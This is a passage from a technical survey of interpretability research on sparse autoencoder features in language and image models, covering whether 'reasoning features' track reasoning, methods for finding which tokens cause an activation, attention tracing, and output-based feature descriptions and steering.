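The benefit did not carry over well to other models. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell slightly in Gemma 2 9B. Even in GPT-2, some of the gain seems to come from features firing more readily. In a separate check, the share of rare features that still fired when their text was paraphrased rose from 69% to 75.5%, but the share that fired on a paraphrase of some *other* text also rose, from 45% to 51%. A feature that fires on everything would have perfect sensitivity, so a repair has to increase the difference between these two rates, which rose only from 24 to 24.5 percentage points.

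### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

Near misses matter most when a label names something abstract. Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by picking those that fire much more on text that works through a problem step by step than on other text. But step-by-step text also contains more phrases like "wait", "let's" and "first, I need to", so a feature that detects those phrases would be picked too.

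Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs are likely to learn recurring phrases rather than reasoning itself. In their simplified model, the activity vector has one component for a recurring phrase, while reasoning varies so much that it is spread over many directions. The L1 penalty shrinks each component by λ/2 and removes any smaller than that. If both parts have strength 1, reasoning is spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.3, the phrase keeps 0.7 of its strength. Each reasoning component has a typical size of 0.1, so it survives about 0.3% of the time. An SAE could therefore lose the reasoning and keep the phrase, though whether real models spread reasoning so evenly is an open question.

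To test actual features, the researchers chose the 100 in each SAE that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in reasoning text and inserted three of them into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. They also tried short phrases, for a total of eight methods, and counted whichever had the largest effect. They measured the effect by Cohen's d:

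d = (mean activation with the tokens − mean activation without them) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These are some of the results for features chosen with a set of mathematics problems, as percentages of the features tested:

| Model | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
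| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

Ma and colleagues report that in their main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the features fire after a few tokens are inserted. That range includes small effects, and at d = 0.2 two bell-shaped distributions still overlap by 92%. Between 23% and 66% of the features show large effects in the main experiments. Large effects were rare in the Gemma 2 models.

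Mean activations can also overstate the effect of the inserted tokens. For Gemma 3 12B, the mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with the tokens inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the tokens appear to account for nearly all of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests that the tokens account for about a third of the difference. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the means.

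### Testing the features that words did not explain

A feature might still represent reasoning even if the inserted tokens had a negligible effect on it. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 such features from each SAE and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might respond to. It then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the top examples to remove the pattern while keeping the reasoning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that maximum.

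One feature in Gemma 3 4B fires on a passage about a girl who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, in which the writer says "the operation I need to perform is subtraction". It also fires on a description of someone who "comprehensively" stocked an office break room with coffee and "next" organized the power cables. When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem without the first-person narration, the feature did not fire, although the new version still subtracted 4 from 7. For this feature, "first-person accounts of doing something step by step" is a much better explanation than "reasoning".

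Gemini found none of the 248 features in the main experiments to be a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, because Gemini needed only three successes of each kind to reject a feature and had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round. Even a feature that fired on 90% of paraphrases would fail at least three times in 50 attempts about 89% of the time. But the search usually ended within two rounds, and such a feature would fail at least three times in ten attempts only 7% of the time. Most of these features therefore seem to be much less reliable than that.

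Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One feature fires on a passage that multiplies 63 by 400 by first multiplying 63 by 4. The paraphrase of that passage leaves out the calculation and says that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications simpler. The same feature's near misses include a plan for packing china to keep it from breaking, which some people would also call reasoning. Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final classification, so a blinded check by human readers, like the one Tian and colleagues ran, would make the result more convincing.

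When Ma and colleagues repeated the feature selection in the Gemma 3 models with a dataset of general questions instead of mathematics, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same. This gives some independent support to the view that the selected features respond to the style of a dataset, since features for reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists.

Inserting tokens shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature is unrelated to reasoning. A feature that marks the point where a writer reconsiders an answer should fire on "wait", for example. Ma and colleagues accept that a feature may respond to both the words and the reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass their tests alone. But a feature that fires on text about a stocked break room and not on a reworded subtraction cannot be used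 to tell whether a model is reasoning, so calling it a "reasoning feature" would be misleading.

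## Finding the words that cause an activation

Inserting words into ordinary text, as Ma and colleagues did, can show that those words are enough to activate a feature. To explain an activation in an existing passage, a researcher has to find which words in the passage caused it, and the highlighted word, where the feature fires, may not be one of them. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that fires on the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black" because of the earlier "blackboard". The feature fires when a token has appeared before with "board" straight after it, and it makes the model more likely to predict "board" again. The tokens it fires on in different passages need have nothing else in common, so someone who compared only the highlighted tokens would find no pattern.

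### How an earlier word reaches a later token

Language models move information between tokens with attention heads. At position t, the output of one head is

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ · V xᵢ

where the sum covers position t and all earlier positions. Here xᵢ is the activity vector at position i, and V is a matrix that determines what the head copies from it. The attention weights aₜᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing the vector at t with the vector at each position i.

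Suppose a text includes "Which pass option is best?" and an attention head at "pass" gives most of its weight to "Which". The model adds the head's output to the vector at "pass", so a feature in a later layer can fire on "pass" because of "Which". Every layer repeats this, so the vector at a token can eventually contain information from anywhere earlier in the text. The shading on a feature's top examples shows where the feature fired, but not where the information came from.

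### Changing one word at a time

The simplest way to find a trigger is to change each earlier word and record the new activation. For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 6.0 (an invented number) on "then" in "If the shop is closed, then".

| Word | Activation after deleting it | Replacement | Activation after replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.3 | Since | 0.9 |
| the | 5.8 | this | 5.9 |
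| shop | 4.9 | bank | 6.0 |
| is | 5.2 | was | 5.9 |
| closed | 3.6 | open | 6.0 |

"If" is the trigger, since deleting it removes 95% of the activation. Deletion and replacement give different results for "closed". Deleting it lowers the activation by 40%, but it also leaves "If the shop is, then", which a model would rarely have seen in training, so the drop may be a reaction to the broken grammar. Replacement keeps the grammar, but it only tests whether the difference between two words matters. If we had replaced "If" with "Whenever" and the feature had still fired, we could not conclude that "If" was irrelevant, because the feature might respond to both.

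Changing one word at a time can also miss words that activate a feature if another word in the passage is enough to activate it. In a passage about a dog and a cat, a feature for pets might keep firing when we delete either word, so neither would seem important. Deleting both would reveal the cause. But 30 earlier words form 435 pairs and over a billion combinations of all sizes, so nobody can test every combination.

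### The shortest ending that activates the feature

A method called Neuron to Graph reduces the number of tests by first discarding the text a feature doesn't need. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, developed it for neurons, and Gao and colleagues adapted it for SAE features:

1. Take a passage that ends at a firing token.
2. Cut tokens from the front, and keep the shortest ending on which the activation is still at least half of its original value.
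3. Replace each remaining token with a padding token, which is a meaningless filler. If the feature still fires, any token can go in that position, so mark it as a wildcard.
4. Add a padding token at the beginning. If this changes the result, the pattern depends on how far into the text the words are.
5. Combine the patterns from several passages, and test them on other text.

For the sentence about the shop, the result would be "If", five wildcards (the comma is a token too) and "then". This pattern is easy to understand but too narrow, because it doesn't match "If it rains, then", which has only three tokens between the two words. The method needs several passages partly to collect such variants.

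Foote and colleagues also search for variants by using DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts missing words, to generate replacements for the important words. They keep the replacements that preserve at least half of the activation. They tested the method on every neuron of a six-layer model, building each neuron's patterns from ten of its top 20 passages and checking them on the other ten. For comparison, they tried a list of the tokens on which the neuron had fired, with no context, and a list that also required the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

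| Method | First layer: firings predicted | First layer: predictions correct | Last layer: firings predicted | Last layer: predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing token only | 89% | 45% | 81% | 20% |
| Neuron to Graph | 84% | 67% | 68% | 38% |
| Firing token and five exact tokens before it | 13% | 97% | 26% | 86% |

In the last layer, predicting from the firing token alone catches most of a neuron's strong activations, but four out of five predictions are wrong, so the context matters. Requiring the exact context, however, misses most of the activations. Neuron to Graph falls between the two and does worse in later layers, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract things. All the test passages came from the neurons' top examples, so the figures do not measure how often the patterns would be wrong on ordinary text.

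### What the patterns show about SAE features

Gao and colleagues chose this method because it takes little compute. A program can search any amount of text for a pattern and count how often the feature doesn't activate on a match. Testing an English explanation this way would have required running GPT-4 on all that text. The count reveals explanations that look right but are too broad, like "stop" for the "don't stop" feature. Gao and colleagues warn that this mistake becomes more serious in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

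Gao and colleagues built each feature's token patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and used another 16 to measure what share of activations they covered. One feature fires in passages about pranks and puns. Its patterns covered 56% of the activations, and the feature fired on 97% of the matches. For another feature, which fires among the digits of dates, times and codes, the figures were 5% and 6%. Either that feature has no consistent meaning or its rule is too complicated for a list of token patterns. They acknowledge that the method can only capture very simple patterns.

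Gao and colleagues also compared TopK and ReLU SAEs with the same number of features and a similar number active at a time. The patterns covered a share of the activations more than 1.5 times as large in the TopK SAEs as in the ReLU SAEs. TopK features fired on a slightly smaller share of the matches, but still more than 0.9 times the share for ReLU. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations, which is plausible because the random samples included weak activations, and TopK removes most of those. But a weak activation with a subtle cause would also fail to match a simple pattern, so the comparison does not show that everything TopK removes is noise.

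### What a short window hides

Gao and colleagues ran their models on only 64 tokens at a time, and say this may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. If the tokens where a feature fires are spread evenly over the 64 positions, a trigger ten tokens earlier will be inside the window 84% of the time, and one 40 tokens earlier only 38% of the time. A trigger 64 or more tokens earlier will never be inside it.

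A short window can cause two problems. If the model processes only a short text, a feature with a distant trigger doesn't activate and may look rare or dead. If the model processes a long text but the reader sees only an excerpt, as when an explainer model gets 32-token passages, the feature activates but the excerpt may not include the cause. The second problem is more likely to produce a wrong explanation, because the reader will look for a pattern in the excerpt anyway.

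The amount of context needed to cause an activation varies between layers. When Foote and colleagues removed tokens from the front of passages, activations faded over a longer stretch of text in later layers than in earlier ones. For single neurons, the activation usually changed in jumps when an important token was removed. One neuron needed both the phrase "category: reptiles" and the token "idae", which ends names such as "Gekkonidae" (the gecko family). Because "idae" could be at various distances, a fixed window might include it in one passage and cut it off in another.

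A researcher can check for this by lengthening the window until the activation stops changing. *Tokenized SAEs* applies a similar test to whole activity vectors, comparing those GPT-2 Small normally produces with those it produces when it can use only the last few tokens.

### Scoring every word at once

Deleting words requires a separate run of the model for each change. Gradient methods instead calculate a score for every word in one backward pass, or a few. If eᵢ is the starting vector of token i and f is the feature's activation, the simplest score is

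sᵢ = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

The gradient ∂f/∂eᵢ says how fast the activation would change if we changed the vector slightly. A small change may have a very different effect from removing the word altogether, so a method called Integrated Gradients averages the gradient while scaling the whole input up from zero:

sᵢ = eᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f(αe)/∂eᵢ dα

Two small examples show how much the choice of method matters. Let a and b be the strengths of two words in a passage, both equal to 1. In the first example either word is enough to activate the feature fully, with f = min(1, a + b). In the second the feature needs both, with f = max(0, a + b − 1). The activation is 1 in both cases, and each method gives the two words the same score:

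| | Drop after deleting one word | Gradient score | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Both words are needed | 1 | 1 | ½ |

When either word is enough, deletion and the simple gradient don't identify either one as a cause. Integrated Gradients gives both words credit, but the scores are the same as when both words are needed, so they don't distinguish the two cases. All the methods are working correctly, but they measure different things, and someone who reads a score from any of them as "how much this word caused the activation" may draw the wrong conclusion.

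Rankings can also differ widely in practice. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranks the SAE features of an image model by their influence on the vector that summarises the whole image. The second-ranked feature fell to 146th when the ranking used sensitivity to small changes and ignored how strongly each feature fired.

### The effective receptive field of an image feature

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, apply such scores to SAE features of an image model and call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field. In image recognition, a unit's "receptive field" usually means the region of the input that could influence it at all. An effective receptive field is specific to a single activation and shows which parts of the input actually contributed to it.

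The model is the image half of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. It divides a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, using attention to move information between them. For each layer, Han and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on 500 million patches. Most features fired on the part of the picture that matched their meaning, such as a face, but others fired on patches scattered across the picture.

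Han and colleagues' main example of a scattered feature is "Despair". In one picture it fires most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but the effective receptive field highlights spilled pills elsewhere. They say the feature fires only when a picture contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. The abstract describes a similar "roaring face" feature, which needs eyes and a nose together, not just an open mouth, but the paper presents no experiment on it.

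The researchers called their method Causal Feature Explanation, or CaFE, and used insertion tests to check it. They started with a blank picture, added the original patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the activation returned. The baseline ranked patches by how strongly the feature fired on them. They compared it with four ways of calculating effective receptive fields:

- simple gradients
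- Integrated Gradients
- KernelSHAP, which hides many combinations of patches and estimates each patch's contribution
- AttnLRP, which passes the activation backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step, with special rules for attention.

Patches chosen by effective receptive field restored the activation much faster than the baseline, and AttnLRP did best. Even features that fire in the expected place showed a modest improvement.

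These tests show that the highlighted patches activate the feature better than the patches where it fires, but not that a feature needs two things together. In the small examples above, Integrated Gradients gave two causes the same scores whether the feature needed both or only one. To test the claim about "Despair", one would show the model pictures with only the pills, only the face, both, and neither. The claim about the eyes and nose of the "roaring face" would need the same kind of test.

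A mostly blank picture is also unlike the model's usual inputs. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, expands the "Ca" in the method's name as "Concept-Anchored" instead of "Causal" and describes the insertion test as a proxy for whether the highlighted patches are sufficient. The researchers also tested links between concepts in different layers of another image model. Integrated Gradients did best on that task, so the best method for one task may not be the best for another.

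### What the images suggest about text

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how common scattered features are. Before layer 9 they found few scattered features, and all of them fired on a special token that summarises the picture and has no location in it. The share was highest in layer 22, at about 14%. If those 100 features are like a random sample, the true share in that layer is probably between 8% and 22%.

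Features in later layers were often abstract. One, called "Three" in the follow-up, fires on seemingly arbitrary patches. Its effective receptive fields highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The patches where the feature fires don't show this pattern on their own.

Language models also use attention, so we should expect the trigger and the firing token to be further apart in their later layers too. Han and colleagues suggest extending their method to text, but their 14% figure is weak evidence about language models. An image patch can receive information from every other patch, while a token can receive it only from earlier tokens. Language models also learn to predict what comes next, which encourages them to move information to the position where it will help a prediction. Insertion tests are harder to adapt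 to text as well, because a few words removed from their context lose their grammar and perhaps their meaning.

### Tracing a text feature to its source

For text, an SAE trained on the output of an attention layer allows a more direct calculation. If w is the feature's list of encoder weights, the value that determines whether it fires is

w · yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ · (w · V xᵢ)

apart from a constant. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one earlier position, so there is no need to delete anything. With several heads, one adds up their contributions. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. They applied it to three features of a two-layer model over 10 million tokens and calculated how much of the variation in the contributions came from the expected words:

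| Feature | Expected source | All activations | Strong activations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a question that starts with "Which" | "Which" | over 50% | over 95% |
| In text about pets | "dog", "pet", "canine" and similar words | most | over 90% |
| "board" comes next because of a repetition | "board" | most | over 99.9% |

An activation is "strong" if it is above 2 for the first two features or above 5 for the third. Strong activations have a clear source, while some weak ones have other sources.

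The result for "board" held on new text. The feature did not fire on "chalk" at the end of a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, although the model assigned high probability to "board" as the next token. It did fire when "chalkboard" had already appeared in the sentence. The feature therefore depends on the repetition as well as the prediction.

The calculation identifies a position, but the word at that position may not be what caused the activation. By the second layer, the vector at "Which" may already contain information from earlier words. Kissane and colleagues can trace a contribution back through several attention layers, but not through the layers of neurons between them, where effects don't simply add up. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) propagates importance scores from the features all the way back to the input tokens, which again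 requires choosing between attribution methods.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid the obstacle by replacing the neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, except that it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. If the attention weights are held fixed, the value that determines whether a feature fires is a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens, so a researcher can trace the largest contributions back to the input. For example, an 18-layer model given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" continues with "DAG". The trace leads from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to the answer.

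With transcoders in place of its neurons, the model only approximates the original, predicting the same next token on about half of the test prompts. For each traced prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections that make the output match exactly, then check the trace by changing features in the original model. The effects usually, but not always, agreed with the trace.

### Why attention went to that word

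In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the trace. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention weights, which they hold fixed. A method with fixed weights shows what information a head carried to the firing token, but not why the head took it from that position rather than another. A word can therefore be essential to an activation and still get a score near zero.

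Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by tracing the attention weights themselves. Before a head converts its scores into weights, the score between positions t and i is mostly a sum over pairs of features:

score(t, i) ≈ Σ fⱼ(xₜ) · fₖ(xᵢ) · (dⱼ · M dₖ)

The sum covers every pair of a feature j at position t and a feature k at position i. The d's are the features' directions, and M is a matrix belonging to the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to position i.

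They tried this on a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The earlier method showed only that information came from the first "Sally", while the new one shows that the relevant heads give higher scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. The model represents "Sally" as an aunt's name because an earlier head carried information from the first "Aunt" to the next token. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the scores of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. The first "Aunt" is therefore part of the cause, even though a trace with fixed weights leads only to "Sally".

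This work still deals with single prompts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* states that tools for explaining attention are lacking, and proposes a way to find the groups of features that produce high attention scores.

### Words that keep a feature silent

A word can also prevent an activation through attention. The attention weights add up to 1, so when one word gets more weight, others get less. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 Small that normally fires on "com" at the end of a web address because of the "://" near the beginning. If "twitter" also appears in the text, it takes attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing to the activation itself, so the feature doesn't fire.

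They found possible rules of this kind for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for more in later layers. To test the rules, they added one to four copies of the suppressing word to the beginning of passages that activated a feature. On average, the activation fell further with each copy. In ordinary text, suppressing words appeared in 5% to 25% of the examples that contained a feature's usual pair of words.

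Top examples will rarely reveal that a word suppresses a feature, because passages containing that word are unlikely to be among them. Deleting words from those examples will not reveal it either. The researcher has to add the right word, and the attention head's weights are a good place to look for candidates. Kamath and colleagues can also see negative contributions in their scores, but they still have to pick out the important ones by hand.

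## Comparing when a feature fires with what it does to the output

A receptive field covers only what comes before an activation. When a feature fires, the activity vector also contains the feature's direction, which the rest of the language model uses to predict the next token. The effect on those predictions is separate evidence about what the feature means, and for some features it is much simpler to describe than the text on which they fire.

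### How researchers measure the output side

The quickest measure needs no text at all. A language model ends by computing a score for each possible next token v, which is the dot product of its final activity vector with a list of weights uᵥ. In a one-layer model, feature i therefore adds

fᵢ(x) · (uᵥ · dᵢ)

to the score of token v, apart from a rescaling step. The number uᵥ · dᵢ is the token's logit weight, and the feature promotes the tokens with the highest logit weights. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, so a word with a probability of 1% would rise to about 7%. For a feature in an early layer of a larger model, this calculation leaves out everything that the later layers do with the direction, so it may be badly wrong.

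Bricken and colleagues also changed features while the model was running. In ablation, they set a feature to zero throughout a text and recorded how much worse the model predicted each token. In pinned sampling, they held a feature at a high value and had the model write text, as Templeton and colleagues later did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Ablation helped settle a doubtful case, in which the DNA feature fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT". Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed, so the activation was useful.

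Output effects can also show that a feature reflects more than regularities in the text. SAE training never uses the part of the model after the activity vector, so if a feature promotes a coherent set of tokens, that coherence must come from the model. Bricken and colleagues tested how well the text that activates a feature predicts its output effects. They gave Claude explanations based only on the text where features fired, then asked it to tell promoted tokens from random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

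### When the output explains a mixed field

The feature for "the" in mathematical prose also fires on "this" and "special", so its receptive field looks mixed, but all three words can come just before the kind of noun the feature promotes, such as "theorem". The explanation "a mathematical noun is about to follow" covers all three, while "the word 'the' in mathematics" makes "this" and "special" look like errors.

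The two explanations also lead to different predictions about new text. If the feature marks an upcoming mathematical noun, it should fire on "every" before "integer" but be weak or inactive on "the" before "author", even in a mathematics paper.

In other cases, neither the activating text nor the effect on the output is enough by itself to show what a feature means. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly in sentences about business and financial competition and promotes words about war. A reader would take it for a business feature from its top examples or a military one from its promoted tokens, but it promotes "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

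### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The feature has no simple description in terms of its input because it fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and those places have little else in common. Its input-based explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. Predicting where the feature fires would require much of the same computation the model uses to predict the next word, while describing its effect only requires noticing what the output words have in common.

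They call this an output feature, meaning one that causes a property of the output that is easy to explain in words. To score such explanations, they have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature raised. A scorer model then reads each continuation and calculates how probable the explanation is as a piece of text. The intervention score is

S = average of log p(z | changed text) − average of log p(z | normal text)

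where z is the explanation. If the average log-probability of "words about reputation" rose from −12 to −9, the score would be 3, and the explanation would typically be about 20 times as probable after the changed text.

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to explain, because the model ends up repeating a few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength of intervention. They define strength as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention, which measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. As controls, they scored features of a randomly initialised SAE and real features with randomly assigned explanations. In both cases, the distribution of scores was clearly different from that of real features with their own explanations.

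Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with poor input-based explanations tended to have somewhat better output-based ones. Many features that the usual pipeline would have dismissed had effects that were easy to describe. But each feature had two explanations, one written from its inputs and one from its effects, so the correlation does not mean that a good input-based explanation predicts the wrong effect. All the features also came from layer 32 of 42, which is late enough for many of them to be close to the output.

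### Features near the input and features near the output

The layer matters a great deal, according to Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each one promotes most, based on its logit weights. Each feature then got two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's strongest firing tokens that are also on its list of promoted tokens.
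- The output score shows whether raising the feature really makes the model predict a token on that list. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature raised, and the score is p · (1 − r/V) for the best-placed token on the list, where p is its probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. (They subtract the same quantity without the intervention, which is usually close to zero.)

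In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary", and variants of "primary" top its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is practically zero. When Arad and colleagues raised it as far as they could, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was raised moderately, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

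A feature with an input score of 0 can still have a clear receptive field. It fires on different tokens from the ones it promotes, as one would expect of a feature that helps to predict the next word. The feature for "the" in mathematics, for example, fires on "the" and promotes "theorem", so it could score 0 and still have a good explanation.

The output score is more useful for choosing which features to steer with. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues had these results with an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

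| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement, which fits the gap between the first and third rows, but part of it comes from other differences in how they steered. Filtering their own features improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

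A feature's name can fit its receptive field well and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone raises its activation. It is also risky to infer what a feature responds to from the effect of raising it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two directions that steer towards separate tasks on their own but towards an unrelated third task when added together. These directions came from optimisation, not from an SAE, and nobody knows how many SAE features behave this way, though Hewitt sees no reason to regard SAE directions as more natural. Still, a feature's effect at ten times its usual activation may be little evidence of its effect at the usual one. It is safer to raise a feature to several levels, including some within its ordinary activation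 range, and to check the result by ablating the feature on text where it fires naturally.

### Descriptions written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether automatic explanations improve when the explainer model sees a feature's effects. They compared three sources of evidence:

- **MaxAct** uses the passages that activate the feature most strongly.
- **VocabProj** uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
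- **TokenChange** uses the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is held at a high value on 32 random passages.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers generated text with the feature raised and with each of two random features raised. GPT-4o mini had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

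MaxAct generally did best on the input test and worst on the output test. For SAE features from the main activity vectors of Gemma 2 2B, its descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. On the input test, a description based on VocabProj and TokenChange together was only 3.5 percentage points behind MaxAct, although the explainer received no passages on which the feature fired. Combining MaxAct with the output-based methods did better still, beating the best single method for Gemma by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

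These tests are fairly lenient. A description passes if one of the five sentences activates the feature and none of the neutral ones do, so it can pass even when sensitivity is low. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions do better here because they give Gemini more chances to include a word that works. This may explain some of the gain from combining methods on the input test, but it would not explain the gain on the output test, where they think shorter descriptions are easier to match to the texts. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

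To see how the descriptions differ, they read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features, considering only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together, as in "trade war" | 23% |
| The output-based one is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Even among features whose descriptions worked, more than half affected the output in a way that the top examples did not show. The 13% with no clear relation are the hardest to give a single name.

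A feature's effect on the output can also help find text that activates it when no such text is known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, and used the output-based descriptions and tokens to make 1,600 prompts for each. Among features from the main activity vectors, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of features from the outputs of neuron layers. The features that fired were not dead, but 73% of them fired on at least one prompt containing only the marker that begins a text and one token. Text that short is unusual, and a model may produce unusual activity on it. Running the same number of random prompts would show how much the descriptions contributed.

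Output-based methods also miss some features' meanings, because they can only describe what the model's vocabulary can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give positional features as an example. A feature that tracks position in a line may affect when the line break comes, but a list of the words it promotes would not show that.

### Reading neurons by what they do

The case for SAEs began with neurons that fire on unrelated kinds of text. In late 2026, several researchers argued that many of these neurons make sense given their effects. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons of an early image model to problems with the model's design rather than to superposition.

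The clearest example is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in text about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's automatic description, which is written from the text that activates it, never mentions "John".

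A neuron can have a simple effect despite a mixed receptive field because it always adds the same list of numbers to the model's activity, multiplied by its activation. Only the size and sign of what it adds can change from token to token. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If that is right, real language models seldom use the arrangement in Bricken and colleagues' small example, where one neuron promotes the next tokens of two unrelated kinds of text.

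In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each activation of a neuron, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then group activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their influence. Others have a few, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. A small sample of the text that activates such a neuron could easily include no examples of the rare mode.

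They report three further results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each token, among the neurons they studied, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- A judge with a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- In the range of strong activations, replacing a neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.

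The second result comes from a detection test against random text, and such tests rarely expose a description that is too broad. All three results also favour strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are most precise where neurons fire strongly, and that some neurons really are polysemantic.

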